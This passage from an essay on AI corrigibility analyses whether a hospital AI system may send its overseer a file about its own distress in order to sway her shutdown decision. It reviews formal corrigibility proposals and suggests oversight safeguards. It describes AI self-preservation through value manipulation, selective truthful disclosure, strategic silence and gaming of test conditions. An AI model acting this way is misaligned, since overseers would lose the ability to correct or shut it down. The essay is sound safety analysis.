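The method in *Corrigibility Transformation* starts by letting the system refuse any update or shutdown request without losing reward, so that it never needs to prevent one. For each action, the system then receives the reward it would have received if it had refused, plus a small bonus for accepting. If the bonus is 1 and sending the file reduces the reward by 0.1, staying silent and accepting shutdown earns 21, while sending the file and accepting shutdown earns 20.9. The difference comes entirely from the reward lost by sending, so the method doesn't strictly discourage an obstructive act that loses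 no reward. A language model can send a file with almost no loss. The paper relies on the developers' original goal to keep the human informed, and it sets aside the question of which moment's preferences should count.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt define a property they call *shutdown instructability*, which covers the human's decision as well as the system's motives. Let *H* = 0 mean that the human asks for shutdown, *S* = 0 that the system shuts down, *U* the human's utility, and *U*(*S*=0) the utility she would have if the system shut down. A shutdown-instructable system meets these conditions:

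- *Obedience*: P(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1. If someone makes the request, the system certainly shuts down.
- *Vigilance*: if E[*U*] < E[*U*(*S*=0)], given what the human knows, then *H* = 0. The human asks for shutdown whenever she has reason to expect that continuing would be worse.
- *Caution*: E[*U*(*S*=0)] ≥ 0. Shutting the system down leaves her no worse off than a neutral level of 0.

Vigilance, obedience and caution together guarantee that the human's expected utility is at least 0. A vigilant human asks for shutdown when continuing looks worse than stopping, and an obedient system complies, so she never expects to do worse than she would by stopping. Caution ensures that stopping has an expected utility of at least 0. Without caution, a system could avoid shutdown by making itself so indispensable that nobody would dare switch it off.

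The definition assumes that the human has one utility function. The hospital's overseer has one before seeing the file and another after, so the result depends on which one *U* represents.

| Values used for *U* | The system sends nothing | The system sends the file |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier values throughout | Meets every condition | Fails vigilance: she leaves it on at −2 when shutdown is worth 0 |
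| Later values throughout | Fails caution: shutdown is worth −5 | Fails caution |
| The values she holds when she decides | Meets every condition | Fails caution |

The file fails in every row. In the last row, it makes the system indispensable in a way Carey and Everitt probably didn't have in mind. The hospital could manage well without the system, but the overseer now minds switching it off.

This doesn't show that the file is manipulative, because the conditions favor shutdown from the start. Under them, a vigilant human may ask for shutdown more often than she needs to. Suppose the system itself gave the overseer the nurse's true account of the night on the ward, and the overseer shut it down as a result. By her earlier values the shutdown is unnecessary, which the definition permits, and by her later values it is necessary. So the system may always send her material that turns her against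 it, but not material that turns her in its favor. This bias is sensible for a system that might be dangerous, but it also means that an overseer would rarely learn of any harm that shutdown does to the system.

Carey and Everitt acknowledge the larger gap. Under their definition, a system can't use threats or deception to avoid shutdown, but it can still influence the human's mood and preferences, provided that letting it continue does her enough good overall. Such a system might cure cancer while manipulating her into giving it more computing power. They define the property by the system's behavior rather than its intent, which makes the property easier to test.

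Carey and Everitt's analysis includes a test for changed values. A system is *non-obstructive* if the human would do at least as well as under shutdown even if her values, and her behavior along with them, had been different. They prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to non-obstruction, for changes that leave the human vigilant. But these changes come from outside, so the test shows whether the system would serve her under either set of values without addressing whether the system itself may change them.

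To train for these conditions directly, developers would need to know the human's true utility function. Carey and Everitt note that if developers knew this function, they could have the system pursue it and would hardly need instructions. In the hospital case, developers would also have to choose between two utility functions.

### A duty to tell the truth

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, avoids a single overall reward, having proved that no such reward can meet every requirement of corrigibility in all the situations the paper considers. The system instead has five objectives in strict order of priority:

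1. Defer to the human.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid actions with large or irreversible effects.
5. Do the assigned task well.

The weights are far enough apart that no gain on a lower objective can make up for a loss on a higher one. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game where the system can act at once, wait for permission or switch itself off, it waits, leaves the switch alone and sends only true messages.

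The truthfulness objective gives +1 if every message the system sends is true, and −1 otherwise. The file earns +1. Silence does too, because it contains no false message, and so would a single accurate page chosen because it is the most moving. The file also leaves the off switch working and changes only whether the overseer will press it. If the truthful options tie on every safety objective, the task objective decides between them. A system whose task reward is higher when it keeps running will then send the file, while one whose task reward matches the overseer's earlier utilities will stay silent.

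Nayebi also proves that the human benefits overall, but the proof assumes a vigilant overseer who switches the system off whenever the task utilities favor doing so. Once the file has changed her values, she no longer does this as judged by her earlier utilities, so the guarantee fails. A designer could try to fix this by adding the overseer's values to the list of quantities whose changes the fourth objective penalizes. The system would then avoid sending the file, but it would also avoid showing her the footage of its own worst night or teaching her anything when she asked about ethics.

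### Empowering the overseer

Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose that an AI model's one overriding goal should be to empower the person it serves to understand, guide, modify and control it. Such a model would volunteer its internal states, reasoning, uncertainties and possible flaws in a form that person can understand. This seems to favor sending the file, perhaps before the overseer asks.

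But their model should also ask for guidance before irreversible or ambiguous decisions, and reading the file is hard to reverse. In one of their training examples, a system notices that it is using more resources than it needs. It can always use more later but can't recover what it has spent, so it cuts back and checks with its user. In another, the system learns English and tells its user that if this was a mistake, it will do its best to forget. An overseer who leaves a file closed today can still read it tomorrow, but once she has read it, she can't choose to forget it. By the same reasoning, the system should tell her that the file exists and let her decide whether to read it. But if the hospital plans to dismantle the system as soon as it is off, waiting to read the file would mean losing the chance to act on it.

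Potham and Harms present a research program, not results. Their planned tests include checking for gradual manipulation, so they would need a way to recognize it. An overseer who comes to understand the system better but becomes less willing to switch it off has gained power over it in one sense but lost some in another.

### Influence she would endorse now

In the discussion under Armstrong's post, Christiano proposes relying on questions rather than a formula. If someone asked whether he wanted his AI to make him value something without his knowledge, he would say no, however pleasant the conversation was. He could also ask the AI what it was trying to achieve. If it admitted that it wanted to change his beliefs, he would tell it that he didn't endorse this, and a corrigible AI would stop. If it hid its aim, he could keep asking related questions, and it would have to tell increasingly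 elaborate lies. Christiano hopes that such questioning would cleanly separate corrigible systems from the rest.

Armstrong doubted this because true answers can mislead. The valet who arranges a billionaire's photo albums could truthfully say that he was trying to help the old man write his will as well as possible. The hospital's system could likewise say that it was answering the overseer's question as fully as it could.

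Armstrong's deeper worry is that an AI might be able to convince anyone of anything in a gentle, enjoyable hour. Banning particular techniques would then not be enough, and designers would have to judge the AI by the values people ended up with. To do that, they would need to know what people should value, and an AI that knew this could act on it directly. Armstrong still favors more modest tools, such as indifference, accurate answers, and rival AIs that expose anything hidden in a proposal. He expects that at best they would turn manipulation from a directed push into a random walk. That would be an improvement for an overseer, since files that moved her at random would push her towards shutdown about as often as away from it.

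Questioning can fail even if the AI hides nothing. Wei Dai imagined an AI that openly offers to lay out the main arguments for and against a value that Christiano doesn't yet hold. It is honest, but it overrates certain kinds of argument and, in trying to be clear, happens to make them very persuasive. Christiano could question it at length, get only honest answers, and still be convinced of something wrong. He accepted that such errors could happen, but replied that people also make moral mistakes when they deliberate alone. He also suggested that schooling, changes in work and weaker family ties over the past few centuries may have changed people's values, in ways they didn't endorse, more than AI will.

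In a related exchange, a user asks an AI to help him survive. Among other things, it converts him to a religion so that he will have a church as a support group. The AI is sincerely trying to help. Its supervisors see religious teaching as ordinary education, or wrongly assume that the user does, and nobody intervenes. One participant replied that an AI that educates or manipulates you at your request has only done what you told it to do. On this view, an AI is still corrigible if it disconnects its shutdown button because you asked it to, but not if it does so because you asked it to keep you safe. The user asked only for help surviving, so his conversion resembles the second case, except that the AI changed his judgment instead of a piece of equipment. The participant wondered whether corrigibility might be ill-defined here.

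The hospital system's behavior is easier to justify than that of the AI that made a convert, because the hospital's overseer did ask a question. Whether it is justified depends on why the system sent the file. Another commenter on Armstrong's post argued that an AI that steers the billionaire towards charities with low administrative costs is corrigible if it does so because he is frugal, but not if it does so because those charities are easier for it to evaluate. Even in the first case, the commenter added, the AI would ideally describe the different ways he might be persuaded and ask which he would endorse.

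Engineers could look for the motive without relying on the system's own account. They could run many copies of the system, telling half that the overseer tends to spare machines after reading such files and the other half that she tends to lose patience with them. If the system is only answering her question, it should send the file about as often in both groups. If 95% of the copies that expect mercy send the file and only 40% of the others do, the system is choosing what to send for its effect on her. This test is an inference from the debate, and it fails if the system recognizes it as a test.

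### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, a model should help users make their own best decisions without steering them with an agenda, and be willing to explore any topic from any perspective. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI also commits not to use system messages, the standing instructions that precede a user's own, to compromise the model's objectivity in its products.

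The October 2025 version from OpenAI (2025) rules out self-preservation and evading shutdown as goals for the model to pursue in their own right. An OpenAI model in the hospital system's place would therefore not be allowed to send the file in order to stay on. It could still send the file to answer a question, and the overseer would read the same pages. According to the document, its broad goals can't settle complex cases in which they conflict, so it relies on an order of authority among instructions. The overseer's question came with no instruction about material that might change her values.

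Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models gives the highest priority to safety, meaning not undermining legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct the model. A model that resisted its own shutdown would plainly violate this, but it is less clear whether the file undermines oversight. The constitution treats it as a red flag for manipulation if someone would be upset to learn how the model tried to influence them. That test doesn't settle the question either, because the earlier overseer would object to the file and the later one is glad of it.

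Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good judgment to imposing strict rules, but it makes exceptions where mistakes would be very harmful, where individual judgment may not be robust enough, or where a lack of firm commitments would give others an incentive to manipulate. A system's account of its own distress, sent to the person about to switch it off, seems to meet all three conditions. That is a reason for people to write a rule for such messages in advance, even for a model with excellent judgment.

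These documents describe how the companies intend their models to behave, and Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) warns that the models' outputs might not always live up to its ideals. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and some models the company builds for specialized uses don't fully fit it. A hospital that buys a specialized scheduling system therefore can't assume that either company's document settles what the system may tell its overseer.

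### Silence

An AI that tells its overseer nothing also influences the decision. The essay *Unconditional corrigibility is dangerous* describes an AI that does exactly what its human leader orders but still decides the outcome by choosing what the leader hears. The essay presents recommendation algorithms as a primitive version of this, since they follow users' preferences while shaping them.

If the hospital's system can predict how its overseer will respond to the file, it determines her decision by choosing whether to send it. She asked for anything else she would want to know, and the system may even be able to answer "no" truthfully. By her earlier values, she would not want to know about the file, because reading it would lead her to a worse decision.

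A system that follows a rule against sending its overseer anything that would change her values could hide its own failures. If authentic footage of the night the patient died would change her values, the system would have to withhold it, and few people would say that protects the overseer's autonomy.

Sending everything isn't neutral either. The system could produce thousands of accurate pages about itself, and the overseer would read some first and most not at all. Armstrong suggests that the billionaire's valet should bring a representative cross-section of the photos, or ask the old man for his criteria and choose by those. But a sample can only be representative of an agreed collection, and nobody has agreed how many pages about the machine's inner states should go with each page about the patients, so someone's values will decide the proportion.

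The system can't find a way to answer without influencing her decision. The hospital can still take the choice of how to answer away from the system by deciding beforehand what kinds of material it must send and having someone else select and arrange that material.

### Asking for consent in advance

Dai's honest AI and the commenter's ideal AI both ask before they persuade, and Potham and Harms want models to seek guidance before irreversible steps. Under this approach, the hospital system would tell the overseer that it has an account of its inner states during a halt, that the account contains nothing about faults, and that it might change how she feels about shutdown. She would then choose whether to read it.

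She should refuse by her earlier values, so asking for her consent at that moment works much like a rule that her earlier verdict always wins. The offer itself may also influence her, since even mentioning distress could draw her attention to it.

She could instead consent to a kind of information long before any decision depends on it, when she doesn't know what a particular file will contain. Suppose some files about the system's inner workings include an infallible check for defects, worth 7 to her, and the others only change her values, which she counts as a loss of 2. If a share *p* of the files include the check, her expected gain from agreeing to read them all is 7*p* − 2(1 − *p*), which is positive if *p* is above 2/9 (about 0.22). Above that share, she can rationally agree, by her earlier values, to a policy that will sometimes change them.

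The system could also abuse this arrangement by bundling one useful check with several emotionally moving files, so that she had to accept them together. Someone other than the system should define the categories, and engineers should separate findings about faults from everything else. The hospital also has a say, because the overseer consents on behalf of patients. Its policy might require her to hear about any death the system caused, even if she would rather not know.

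### Plain facts first

The hospital could give the overseer a short factual summary before the full file. The summary would state that halting the system triggers states that work like distress, how long they last, and that the engineers found nothing new about faults. She would write down her decision and how likely she thinks a defect is, and then read the rest. Courts similarly admit a fact but restrict photographs that would inflame a jury, though applying this idea to correction decisions is an inference.

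She already knew about these states in outline, so she would still choose shutdown after reading the summary, and only the detailed file would change her mind. The hospital would learn that her new concern depends on detail, which doesn't discredit it. The details may have let her understand the states, or only made the states harder to ignore. If the summary alone had changed her mind, she could more easily explain her reasons to someone else.

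The method is more useful against factual mistakes. If the nurse's account frightens her into thinking a defect is more likely, she or a colleague can check her new estimate against the figure she wrote down and correct it. That would keep an illegitimate change of belief from being mistaken for a change of values.

Writing down a first answer can also make people reluctant to change it. The overseer may defend shutdown because she has already signed her name to it, and a hospital that always gives plain facts first would then slightly favor earlier verdicts. The hospital also has to decide which descriptions count as plain, since "states that work like distress" is already more sympathetic than "elevated avoidance signals".

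### Recording the earlier verdict

Before she reads the file, the overseer could record her decision, how likely she thinks a defect is, her utilities and her reasons. This suggestion is also an inference, based on how hard it is to find out afterwards what someone used to value.

The reasons matter more than the numbers, because they could show whether she had considered the machine's states and dismissed them or had never thought about them. She could also record her answers to a few conditional questions that distinguish a change of belief from a change of values.

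The record wouldn't show which verdict to follow, and an overseer may write down numbers she has never thought hard about. The system also shouldn't be able to read the record, because it could then look for the mildest file that would bring the utility of shutdown below −2, which is what it needs to stay on. A small, targeted change would attract less suspicion than a large one.

### A second overseer

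The hospital could ask a colleague who hasn't seen the file to make the same decision. The corrigibility literature doesn't appear to contain this proposal, but it follows from the worry that a system could search for files that would sway a particular person. Suppose the system has ten accurate files, each with an independent 0.1 chance of reversing the overseer's decision. If she reads all ten, the chance that at least one reverses it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. The files can't affect the decision of a colleague who reads none of them.

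If the colleague's decision always prevailed, the hospital would in effect be keeping the first overseer's earlier verdict. The hospital would do better to have him judge her reasons without reading the file. She writes down why shutdown now seems worse to her. If her colleague is convinced, the system stays on with the support of someone it never had a chance to influence. If he isn't, the hospital knows that her new verdict depends on having read the file, as a religious convert's advice may depend on having converted.

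She should give her reasons in writing, since an overseer who has been deeply moved can be as persuasive in conversation as any file. Her colleague may also have started with different values. If he had always put shutdown at −3, he would keep the system running without reading any file, so his agreement would not be evidence that her file was harmless. Both therefore need to record their utilities before either reads anything.

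*Human Control* mentions another proposal, in which AI advisers debate a plan's merits in front of the human. In the hospital, one adviser might present the file and another the footage from the ward. The order of speaking could determine the outcome, as it did when the overseer saw the same two items in different orders. To check for this, two overseers could hear the debate in opposite orders and compare their decisions.

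### A reversible pause

Comparing verdicts takes time, and the hospital could pause the system while it compares an earlier verdict with a later one. The pause is inferred from two related ideas. Christiano thought a corrigible AI would be conservative about irreversible commitments, and Carey and Everitt mention training methods that favor actions with small or reversible effects.

Halting the system for a week is the cautious choice if the system could do serious damage in that time, but it isn't neutral between the verdicts. If the distress-like states occur whenever someone halts the system, even a temporary halt is a loss of 5 units by the overseer's later values, and switching the system back on doesn't undo that.

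The hospital could instead keep the system running for a week while staff check every blood delivery and drug order by hand. Suppose the extra work lowers the value of a sound system from +10 to +4, and the checks reduce the harm of a defective one from −30 to −3. At a credence of 0.3 that the system is defective, running it with checks is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 3 = 1.9 a year, or about 0.04 for the week. That is slightly better than shutting down at once by the overseer's earlier values, and much better by her later ones. If staff could keep up the checks all year, the hospital would not need to choose between her earlier and later values.

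During the week, the overseer can find out whether her concern lasts. If it faded as quickly as in the earlier example, she would agree with her colleague again by the third day. The nurse could talk to them, and engineers could look for a gentler way to halt the system. The system should send nothing new about itself except evidence of faults. Otherwise, it could send her another file each time her concern faded.

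The pause also needs a fixed end and a default for when the two overseers still disagree. If the default is to keep the system on, a file that persuades only one of them is enough to prevent shutdown, much as a single reachable version of the overseer can block it under the unanimity rule. If the default is to turn the system off, someone could stop a sound system with one harrowing account of its failures. The hospital can choose the default according to how much damage the system could do and how much patients would suffer without it, and should do so before there is a file to read.
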